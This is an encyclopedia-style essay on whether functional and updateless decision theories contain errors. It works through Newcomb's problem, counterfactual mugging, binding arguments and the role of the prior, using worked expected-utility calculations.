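# Whether updateless and functional decision theories contain errors of their own

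## What functional and updateless decision theory were meant to repair

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with certain beliefs and desires should choose among her options. Philosophers have long argued over two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), and there are thought experiments in which followers of each do conspicuously badly. From 2009 on, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong and work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where researchers wanted an exact account of good decisions for artificial agents. Supporters believe the new theories avoid the failures of both CDT and EDT, while critics think they replace those failures with others.

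### The word "if" in expected utility

An agent's utility for an outcome is a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability if she does the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o is a possible outcome, U(o) is that outcome's utility, and P(o if a) is its probability if she does a. The sign Σ means that one adds up the products for all the outcomes. The agent should take the act with the highest total. (The examples below use dollars as units of utility, so a second million is worth as much to her as the first.)

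Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that an agent should maximize expected utility. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that set out FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that the disagreement is over how to work out what would happen if the agent took a given action.

EDT is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, conditional on learning that one does it. It weights the value of each outcome by the ordinary conditional probability P(o ∣ a), which is the probability of outcome o given that the agent learns she does a. CDT is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. The probability it uses is often written P(o ∣ do(a)), with an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. To apply do(a), one sets the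 act to a directly, recalculates whatever lies downstream of it, and leaves everything else as it was.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a sensible person who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learn that she took the $1 bill, you may suspect that she had a reason, such as a nearby stranger who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 bill instead of the $100 bill, with all else the same, she would simply have been poorer. The difference is usually harmless, because the things that correlate with our acts are usually their effects. Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree when an act correlates with something it does not cause.

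### Five problems

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor (often called Omega in this literature) has been right about such choices 99% of the time. Before leaving, she put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. Should the agent take only box B, or both?

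By EDT's sum, her choice is evidence about the forecast:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A follower of EDT takes one box. A follower of CDT reasons that the million is either already in box B or not, and that nothing she does now can change the probability p that it is there. One box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. The predictor can follow this argument too and leaves box B empty, so the follower of CDT usually gets $1,000. A follower of FDT takes one box.

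In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while 1% of people without the lesion get it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. EDT's calculation uses the same numbers as in Newcomb's problem, so a follower of EDT refrains. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke, because refraining would not change whether they have the lesion.

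In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason in exactly the same way choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects because she cannot affect her twin's choice and gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does. Followers of EDT and FDT cooperate.

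In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman is dying in a desert, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, but nobody can make her pay once she is there. Followers of CDT and EDT would keep the money once in the city, so the driver leaves them behind. A follower of FDT would pay, so the driver takes her.

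In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only box B. When both boxes are full, followers of CDT and EDT take both and get $1,001,000, while a follower of FDT takes only box B and gets $1,000,000.

UDT gives the same verdicts as FDT in all five cases, though its verdict on the smoking lesion is open to some dispute because nobody has stated UDT formally enough to settle it.

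The transparent version needs the words "on seeing both boxes full" because without them an agent could resolve to take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there, and then no forecast about her could come true. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this problem by treating every forecast as a forecast of the agent's rule for responding to what she sees.

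### What needed repair

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no consistent agent can both take one box and smoke. In each problem, some process outside her control settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Yet the agent who one-boxes and smokes does best across the two problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a follower of CDT would gladly accept a chance, well in advance, to bind herself to take one box, but would refuse a separate chance to bind herself never to smoke, so the problems differ by her own standards. They think the difference is that the predictor has a model of how the agent reasons, while a lesion does not.

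They put little weight on the lesion problem, which they call "badly confused" because it works only if the agent is unsure of her own desires. Their main argument against EDT involves a letter. Suppose there is a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she will refuse. If she receives the letter and follows EDT, she pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites, even though it does nothing about them. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse.

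The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes expose a fault that CDT and EDT share. Followers of either theory would gladly commit in advance to paying the driver, but once in the city they want to keep the money. LessWrong's encyclopedia page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes UDT as a remedy for this "dynamic inconsistency". Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two cases as the same problem and blame framing for the fact that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. If the cases are equivalent, though, someone who is sure about taking both boxes has a reason to doubt that paying the driver is rational, however decent it may be.

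### From a forum post to a journal article

Eliezer Yudkowsky had talked about a "timeless decision theory" on LessWrong, the forum he started in February 2009, but had not published the details. Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum, got tired of waiting and combined the ideas then in circulation with a few new ones in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which appeared on 13 August 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* did not yet use the name UDT, according to the online *Timeline of decision theory*.

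Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The universe is a program that runs S as one of its parts. S cannot be sure which program this is, so it has a list of candidates. The choice of Y affects how every program that calls S with X continues, and it also affects programs that contain another routine logically equivalent to S. S should return the output that makes the candidates, taken together, run best.

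This procedure does not update any probabilities on X. A program that never calls S with X, and has no logical connection to S's output, runs the same way whatever S returns, so it does not affect the comparison. Evidence still affects the agent's answers. In one of Dai's examples, the agent forecasts the colours of balls drawn from an urn of five red and five white, and the procedure with the best average score is the familiar one of answering with the proportion of the remaining balls that are red.

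The 2009 rule chooses the best output for each input separately, and Dai soon noticed that this can leave an agent's choices poorly coordinated across inputs. In an example from LessWrong, someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers her $10 or $20. She gets nothing unless her choice matches the one she would have made had the coin landed the other way, which the experimenter determines by simulation. If she starts out expecting that she would have chosen $10 in the other case, then $10 is her best choice, and she can get stuck there. Dai's revision of February 2010, UDT1.1, has her compare policies, which are rules specifying an act for every possible observation. The best policy in this example is to choose $20 however the coin lands.

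McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the revised rule out as a formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The letter f stands for a policy. E is one way all the candidate programs might run, with a full history for each, and the sum covers every such E. U(E) is how much the agent values E, and M(f, E) is the probability that E would happen if the agent's algorithm implemented f. The agent finds the policy with the highest total before considering any input, and then, on receiving X, does whatever that policy assigns to X.

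U incorporates the agent's prior, the probabilities she starts with before any of the observations in question. In the simplest case Dai considers, she cares about each candidate world separately, and U(E) = p₁u(E₁) + p₂u(E₂) + …, where p₁ is the prior probability that the first program is the real universe and u(E₁) is the value of that program's history. According to UDT, then, an agent should follow the policy that looks best given her prior, without first conditioning on what she has observed.

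In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, written at MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divided UDT into two ideas: choosing by policy, and treating one's choice as the output of an algorithm that may run in several places. They trace the policy idea to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994, and credit the algorithm idea to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who arrived at it independently. Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT as a theory in its own right in 2017. Levinstein and Soares (2020) then presented it in the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

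FDT is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of the mathematical function one's decision computes, wherever that function is computed. As a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E[V ∣ do(Nₓ = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution and x is what she has observed. G is a graph like Pearl's, except that its arrows show logical dependence as well as physical causation. V is the utility of the outcome and E[…] its expected value. Nₓ is the variable in her model for the output of this procedure when it runs on P, G and x, and the do-operator works as it does in CDT. A follower of CDT intervenes on her physical act, while a follower of FDT intervenes on the procedure's output, on which both her act and any good forecast of it depend.

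Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the act and the forecast subjunctive dependence, meaning that both depend on the output of the same function, whether or not either causes the other. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show that 6288 + 1048 = 7336, and if the sum were different, both displays would be different. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other. A forecast can likewise fail to depend on the agent's decision. Levinstein and Soares point out that if 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor goes only by eye colour, a blue-eyed follower of FDT should take both boxes too.

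The formula uses x only to pick out the node on which she intervenes. She does not update P on x, which is why, in the transparent problem, she leaves behind $1,000 that she can see. Suppose she would take the thousand if she found box B empty. If her procedure outputs "one box" on seeing both boxes full, she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If it outputs "both boxes", she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Both sums give weight to a world in which box B is empty, although she can see that it holds the million.

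### Two changes and six theories

FDT departs from CDT in two ways, and one can make either change without the other. The first change is in what the agent supposes when she weighs an option: that she has learned of her act (evidence), that she has set her act (cause), or that her decision function has a certain output (function). The second is from an updateful theory, which evaluates options with probabilities revised by everything observed so far, to an updateless one, which evaluates policies from the prior.

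MacDermott and colleagues combine the two distinctions to get six theories. In their graphs, each ordinary variable has a parent, called its "mechanism", that determines how the variable behaves. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In the table below, A is the act, O the agent's observations, R her decision rule and U her utility.

| Theory | Quantity the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
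|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U ∣ A, O] | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U ∣ do(A), O], physical causes only | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U ∣ do(A), O], logical dependence included | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U ∣ R] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U ∣ do(R)], physical causes only | one box | one box | defect |
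| FDT | E[U ∣ do(R)], logical dependence included | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the column for the transparent boxes, the result depends only on whether the theory is updateful or updateless, not on what the agent supposes. In the twin dilemma, updating makes no difference because the twins observe nothing, and only the two causal theories lead to defection. So someone who thinks it mad to leave the visible $1,000 objects to all three updateless theories, while someone who finds it unintelligible to suppose a different output for a fixed function objects to the two functional ones.

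The entry for updateless CDT in Newcomb's problem needs a caveat. The theory recommends taking one box because the graph represents the forecast as a physical effect of the agent's rule. That is reasonable if she settles on her rule before the predictor studies her. But if the predictor works from a copy made earlier, nothing she now does to her rule can physically affect that copy. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a version of CDT that chooses policies would still give in to a blackmailer holding such a copy.

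Updateless EDT does rather well in the comparison. It even handles the termite letter, because a policy of paying, judged before the letter arrives, does not change the odds of termites and costs $1,000 whenever the house is sound. MacDermott and colleagues find that it seems to differ from FDT only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect of being ill-defined, and they judge it "probably an adequate substitute". If they are right, much of what FDT achieves comes from its being updateless, and the examples may not require the functional part, which is harder to define.

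It is open to dispute where Dai's own theory, UDT, belongs among the six. LessWrong describes UDT as following EDT's way of thinking about consequences, and quotes Soares as recalling that Dai rejects FDT's causal-style graphs and is holding out for some form of conditioning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows). MacDermott and colleagues prefer to class UDT with FDT, but grant that neither theory has a formal definition that would settle the matter.

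"FDT" sometimes means the formula above and sometimes a family of theories. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their footnotes that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, that some functional decision theorists do not fully endorse the equations, and that others hope for an evidential version without the do-operator. Levinstein and Soares also mention a favoured version that differs from the one they print. An objection to the printed formula may therefore miss the theory that a particular defender holds, and a success for one version does not automatically carry over to the others.

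### Three kinds of alleged error

The complaints against these theories are of different sorts, and an answer to one sort is often no answer to another.

Some critics argue that the theories give wrong advice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice in the transparent Newcomb problem because it guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one box ends up with $1 million and that most people who take both leave with $1,000. The disagreement is about whether the rationality of a choice depends on how well people disposed to make it tend to fare, or on what the choice gets the person now facing it.

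Other complaints concern missing definitions. The FDT formula requires a graph G as input, and the UDT formula requires a function M, which Dai introduced as a "mathematical intuition" to be filled in later. Nobody has a general theory of logical counterfactuals (what would be the case if a computation returned an output that it does not return) from which to build either one. This is hardly noticeable in the famous examples, because whoever describes the problem also draws the graph's arrows. CDT has a milder form of the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a physically accurate description of a machine contains transistors and no single node labelled "the act", so somebody has to decide where to put one. Such gaps do not make any verdict false, but the theory gives no verdict in cases where the missing definition is needed.

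The remaining objection is that an agent built on one of these theories would have assumptions it could never revise. This objection follows the pattern of an argument against CDT. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code and will soon face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copy is made, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because that would make the copy cooperate too. After the copy is made, it would leave its code unchanged and defect. In general, such an agent would replace CDT with a rule that does well in every problem of this type that begins after the rewriting and badly in every one that began before.

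A researcher who already has the agent's original code can exploit this through blackmail. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but is cautious and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse, and the researcher would foresee this change from the original code. The agent declines because it considers the researcher's copy causally separate, and so concludes that nothing it does now can affect the forecast. On one way of drawing the causal graph, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change. More intelligence would not help, because the agent would judge every proposed repair by the standard that needs repairing. UDT and FDT were supposed to supply a better standard, but an agent built with either one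 would also judge proposed changes by the standard it has. Dai has since argued that an agent with any fixed framework would be unable to recognize that framework's faults for the same reason.

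## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a coin toss already lost

A follower of FDT who pays Parfit's driver has already had her life saved, and one who leaves the visible $1,000 behind gets a million dollars. However, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which an updateless agent hands over her money and gets nothing in return.

The agent knows that Omega is honest and an excellent predictor. Omega tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. She must now decide whether to pay. She had never heard of this game before the coin landed, and she will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that it comes up tails in nearly all the worlds of the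 many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. She therefore can't tell herself that another version of her is collecting the $10,000 somewhere.

### The sums before and after the toss

Before the toss, the two policies compare like this:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

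Paying can look good in advance even if the coin is heavily biased towards tails. If heads has probability h, the policy of paying is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, which is positive whenever h is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. Omega doesn't have to predict very well either. If the coin is fair and Omega is right with probability q about both payers and refusers, paying does better on average as long as q is above 50.5%. But once the agent takes into account that the coin landed tails, h is 0, and no prize for heads could make up for the $100. Both sides accept this arithmetic but disagree about which value of h the agent should use.

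Followers of CDT and EDT both use h = 0. A follower of CDT refuses because paying cannot change how the coin landed and would leave her $100 poorer. For a follower of EDT, paying is strong evidence that Omega would have predicted it, just as taking one box was evidence of a favourable prediction in Newcomb's problem. But that prediction earns her money only if the coin lands heads, and she knows it landed tails, so she refuses too.

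To favor paying after tails, an agent has to stop conditioning on what she has observed. Supposing a different output for her decision function isn't enough on its own. An updateful follower of FDT would suppose that Omega's forecast varies with her choice, and would still find that the forecast earns her nothing on tails. Choosing policies instead of acts isn't enough on its own either. As MacDermott and colleagues note, an agent who compares policies but still conditions on what she has observed will not act as she would have precommitted to act. Given tails, the policy of paying is worth −$100, just like the act.

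A follower of UDT pays. In the terms of Dai's 2009 post, her algorithm S has received an input X, "the coin came up tails and Omega wants $100". She gives equal weight to two candidate programs for the universe. In one, the coin lands tails, S runs on X, and its output determines whether she loses $100. In the other, the coin lands heads and Omega asks her for nothing, but works out what S would return on X and gives her $10,000 if the answer is "pay". Returning "pay" therefore affects the outcome in both programs, for an average gain of $4,950, while "refuse" gains her nothing in either. She uses X to identify which output she is choosing, but not to exclude the heads program from the average.

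FDT's published formula leads to the same answer, although Yudkowsky and Soares do not include this case among the nine numbered dilemmas in their paper. The agent intervenes on the output of her procedure for the input "tails" and averages over the coin with her original probabilities:

E[V ∣ do(N_tails = pay)] = 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950

One line of their paper conflicts with this. In analyzing the transparent Newcomb problem, they write an expectation conditional on the agent having seen a full box. Conditioning on tails in the same way would make the value of paying −$100. The line looks like a mistake, because the calculations that follow it do not condition on the full box.

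According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory has no clear answer, though he argued for paying if Omega keeps coming back. In that case a follower of CDT would probably pay too, for the sake of the next round.

The case for refusing also assumes the agent is sure that she is not part of Omega's forecast. Suppose Omega makes the forecast by simulating her in detail, including her seeming to hear that the coin came up tails. Then she might be the simulation, in which case the coin really landed heads and paying earns $10,000 for the person outside. If she values that person's money as her own, even a follower of CDT should pay if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is greater than 1 in 101. Nesov says only that Omega can compute what she would do, which leaves this possibility open. The theories clearly disagree about the case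 only if she can rule it out.

### From "I would have committed" to "I should pay"

If the agent had known about the deal in advance, Nesov observes, she could have made a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega. It is too late for that now. The argument for paying is that this should make no difference:

1. If she had known of the deal before the toss and had the means, she would have bound herself to pay.
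2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to do the act without having bound oneself.
3. So she should pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an argument of this form to defend taking only one transparent box. They add that arranging commitments takes foresight and can cost money, and that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it as soon as they can.

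The claim about what she would have done beforehand is true of someone who knows what Omega offers but not how the coin will land. The agent in the story is never in that position, because she hears of Omega only after the toss. What it would have been wise to commit to before the toss depends on who else she might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If she will meet one or the other, and the probability of meeting No-mega is p, then committing to pay Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and committing to refuse is worth p × $10,000, so she should commit to paying only if p is below about 33%. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, makes a similar point with a demon who rewards people for being disposed to take both of Newcomb's boxes.

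One reply is that she has in fact met Omega and not No-mega. Another commenter objected that an updateless agent is not entitled to this reply, because meeting Omega is an observation like any other. The objection is right, but it does less damage than it seems to, because her policy can be to pay if Omega turns up with this very offer. By her prior, that policy does well unless she thought No-mega at least half as likely as Omega, and for every being who rewards refusers one can imagine another who rewards payers. So the claim is defensible, but it depends on her prior opinion about which strange beings there are, which is not specified in the story.

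Paying without having bound herself is harder to defend than binding herself to pay. Suppose she did sign the contract. On tails, refusing would cost her $1,000 and paying only $100, so followers of CDT and EDT would pay. Without the contract, she doesn't have that reason to pay. Schwarz describes a stronger kind of binding, in which a person turns her future self into something like an automaton that executes the plan. She hands over the $100, but in his view she is no longer deciding anything by then. It was rational to bind herself in either way, but that doesn't give someone who never did so a reason to pay.

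One of Nesov's commenters took the opposite view, arguing that if you want to be the sort of person who does X given Y, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X". Nobody can be a payer without paying, but wanting to be a payer makes sense only for someone who doesn't yet know how the coin landed, or who got heads. The person Omega is asking for money would do better to be a refuser.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states the difficulty well, though he argues for something close to the other side. He criticises a defence of standard decision theory by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, infinite decisions, and binding*. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest, but if she takes infinitely many she loses her place in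 Eden, and by standard theory she takes them all. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame her inability to bind herself, not the theory. Meacham replies that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and that how she would fare in it is irrelevant to the advice she gets in this one. This seems right, but it also counts against the argument for paying, because what an agent would do if she could bind herself doesn't settle what she should do when she can't.

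Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument from commitment is strong because agents who act as they would have precommitted to act end up with more. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a one-boxer in front of a full box can point to the million that her disposition brought her, but someone who pays Omega in counterfactual mugging can point only to money she would have had if the coin had landed the other way.

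Defenders of paying can alter the case so that payers gain however the coin lands. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads as well as on tails, and afterwards gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. Someone who would pay on both gains $9,900 for certain, while someone who would pay on neither gets nothing. This is awkward for anyone who thinks it foolish to care what one would have done had the coin landed the other way. But a follower of EDT can pay here without being updateless. The two requests are so alike that paying on tails is strong evidence that she would have paid on heads, which now earns her money in the world she is in. Unequal requests, say $100 on heads and $200 on tails, would weaken this evidence, but the case would still differ from the original, in which what she would have done on heads earns her nothing.

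### Choosing after the toss

A minute before the toss, someone who now refuses to pay would gladly have promised to, so she still has to explain why her change of mind is not a fault. Schwarz offers an explanation in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, though he is discussing other cases. On his view, an agent should do as well as she can in her present situation, and she directly controls only her present choice. She should treat her choices at other times like those of another person. When two people both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, both would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about.

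He applies this to a puzzle from the philosopher Arif Ahmed called Newcomb Insurance. The agent first faces a small Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box. Then, before she sees what is inside, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. On the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, she takes one box and bets that the forecast was right, and can expect $125. Yet taking both boxes and betting the other way would have earned her $50 more, whatever the forecast was. Schwarz accepts this result because she never makes both choices at once, and he thinks that evaluating them as a single plan "distorts your choice situation".

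In counterfactual mugging, $4,950 is likewise the value of a plan that covers both results of the toss. But when Omega asks the agent for $100, she is choosing whether to pay, not which plan to adopt, and she knows the outcome of each choice.

*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) describes standard theories as giving a special status to the present, when the decision is made. A defender of UDT can ask why the present deserves that status. Pointing out that the agent knows more now doesn't quite answer this, because a follower of UDT is as sure as anyone that the coin landed tails. She just keeps counting what happens on heads. In Dai's formula the histories of both programs contribute to her utility, so the $10,000 keeps half its value even when she knows that she will never see it. Paying is sensible if she really cares about how things would have gone. But if she cares only about the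 world she finds herself in, it is hard to say what mistake she makes by refusing, and utilities written in Dai's way cannot represent that preference.

People's intuitions about the case depend on how it is described. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky thinks most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of the environment and often made such offers, while Nesov remarked that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be taken as advice not to pay. A commenter on Nesov's post replaced Omega with a friend, Bob. While you are out, Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and he asks for his money back. Several people said they would pay Bob. But they may want to keep him as a friend and encourage such favours, whereas Omega offers no friendship and will not return. Unlike Omega, Bob also didn't first predict whether they would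 pay.

### Four older proposals

Well before UDT, philosophers had looked for ways to make it rational to stick to past plans. Their proposals lead to different answers in Nesov's case because the agent has no past plan to stick to.

David Gauthier's constrained maximizer passes up the act that is best for her now if doing so is part of a disposition that is better for her overall. In 1986 Gauthier called a disposition rational if its holder could expect to do at least as well with it as with any alternative. By that test, applied before the toss, she should be disposed to pay Omega and should act on that disposition. In later work, including *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he started from the aim that one's life go as well as possible and asked whether one's reasons for acting must come directly from that aim.

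Parfit (2001) discusses a revised version of Gauthier's view on which one should act on a disposition as long as having it has made one's life go better, with past benefits set against future costs. He objects with the example of a man whose disposition to ignore threats once saved his life. Someone will now blow him to pieces unless he hands over a coconut, and on the revised view he should keep the coconut. But the agent facing Omega need not act on her disposition to pay, because it has brought her no benefits and is about to cost her $100. The revised view therefore supports refusing, although another version of Gauthier's view supports paying.

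In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from 1990, an agent adopts a plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. If she had heard of the deal beforehand and planned to pay, she should pay. In Nesov's version she made no such plan, so the theory gives her no reason to pay.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's formulation. He holds that the rational act is the one that belongs to the best disposition to have had, judged from some earlier "critical point". The agent should pay, even if she never planned to, if that point comes before the toss and the forecast, but should refuse if it comes after tails. Fisher thinks that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people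 actually use the notion of rationality.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory is the closest of the four to UDT. It tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, and he gives the value of a strategy s as:

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

A strategy here assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The sum covers all possible worlds w, iu(w) is the utility she initially gives to w, and ic(w : s) is her initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows s. One can read that supposition either as evidence or as a cause. If heads has probability 1/2, she should pay, and she doesn't need to have resolved earlier to do so, as she would in McClennen's theory. But on the causal reading, she should refuse if Omega based its forecast on facts from before she was born, because her strategy can't affect it.

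Meacham grants that his theory has odd results. It evaluates a strategy as if the agent were sure to follow it, so it implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar should go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she is there. He also considers the objection that people should act on their current credences, not their initial ones. He replies that if this just means they should maximize expected utility by their current credences, it assumes what is in dispute. Otherwise, he says, the theory is justified to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. This reply is fair in the case of Eve's apple, where nearly everyone wants her to stay in Eden, but weak in counterfactual mugging, where people disagree about the prescription.

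It is also unclear which credences count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first ones the agent ever had, and prefers those she ought to have with no evidence, or perhaps those of an ideal subject in her situation. The agent's first credences, as a newborn, would not include any about Omega, and someone with no evidence would lack the evidence about coins that makes 1/2 the obvious credence in heads.

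## The prior an updateless agent never leaves

Most people can start with rather poor credences and let evidence correct them. A follower of UDT keeps judging policies by her prior no matter how much evidence she sees, so it always matters for her which credences count as initial, a question that troubled Meacham.

William MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that deciding by the prior leads to absurdity. He imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he prefers avocado, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He says avocado is the better choice according to the prior, and he takes FDT to recommend it, even though he should obviously have the hummus.

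The researcher Abram Demski, whose remark on a draft had prompted the example, corrected it in the comments. An updateless agent chooses a response to each thing she might learn, and one possible policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Say her prior gives avocado a 70% chance of being her favourite, and that eating her favourite is worth 1 and eating the other is worth 0:

- Always avocado: 0.7
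- Always hummus: 0.3
- Whichever she turns out to like: 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

The last policy is best under the prior itself, and someone who follows it eats hummus once she has found that she likes it. FDT's printed formula gives the same result, as long as x includes what she has tasted, because changing her output for "I like hummus" affects only the worlds in which she likes it.

The correction is right, and it generalizes. Suppose she will observe either x or y, and that what happens after each observation depends only on what she does after it. Write V(x, a) for the expected utility of doing a after seeing x. A policy f is then worth

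EU(f) = P(x) × V(x, f(x)) + P(y) × V(y, f(y))

The agent can maximize the two terms separately. P(x) multiplies the value of every act available after x by the same number, so it doesn't affect which act is best. In problems like this, UDT and an updateful theory recommend the same acts, and an odd prior over the branches does no harm.

In counterfactual mugging, though, what she gets on heads depends on what she would do on tails. She therefore can't maximize the terms separately, and whether she pays depends on the odds her prior gave to heads. When she sees tails, she looks up what her policy says to do in that case, but she doesn't change those odds.

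### Two agents who never come to agree

Two ordinary Bayesians who start from different priors usually come to agree as they share evidence, provided neither has ruled out the truth, but two followers of UDT can share all their evidence and still act differently forever.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an endless mugging based on a single coin toss. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for another $100 every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

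Suppose Omega makes this offer to Ann and Beth, using a coin they both know to be weighted towards tails. Ann's prior for heads is 2% and Beth's is 0.5%. Omega melts the coin after the toss, so nobody can test it. Their priors fall on either side of the break-even point of 1/101, and each week the policy of paying is worth:

- For Ann: 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102
- For Beth: 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50

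Ann and Beth both watched the coin land and are certain that it landed tails, yet Ann pays every week for the rest of her life and Beth never pays. If an engineer had measured the coin's bias beforehand, and would have told them the result however the coin landed, their policies could have depended on the measurement and they might have ended up agreeing. But no amount of film of the coin lying tails up will make them agree, because it only shows them which branch they are in.

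Demski expects many readers who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth, but Wei Dai commented on the post that UDT's behaviour here seemed fine to him. Another commenter pointed out that the case is much like a single mugging paid in instalments. That seems right, because the repetition makes the cost vivid but adds no new reason to refuse. Demski later granted that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition.

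### Worlds that reward what happens elsewhere

Demski thinks another example is more persuasive. In it, an agent's prior gave a 50% chance that she lived in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. She actually lives on Earth, where Omega makes her its usual offer with a fair coin.

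Paying Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth. If the lizards' reward is bigger than that, she refuses, even though she knows she will never meet a lizard. Making Lizard World less likely only raises the reward needed to make her refuse. If her prior gave it one chance in a million, $5 billion would be enough, and the theory doesn't limit how large a reward she can imagine.

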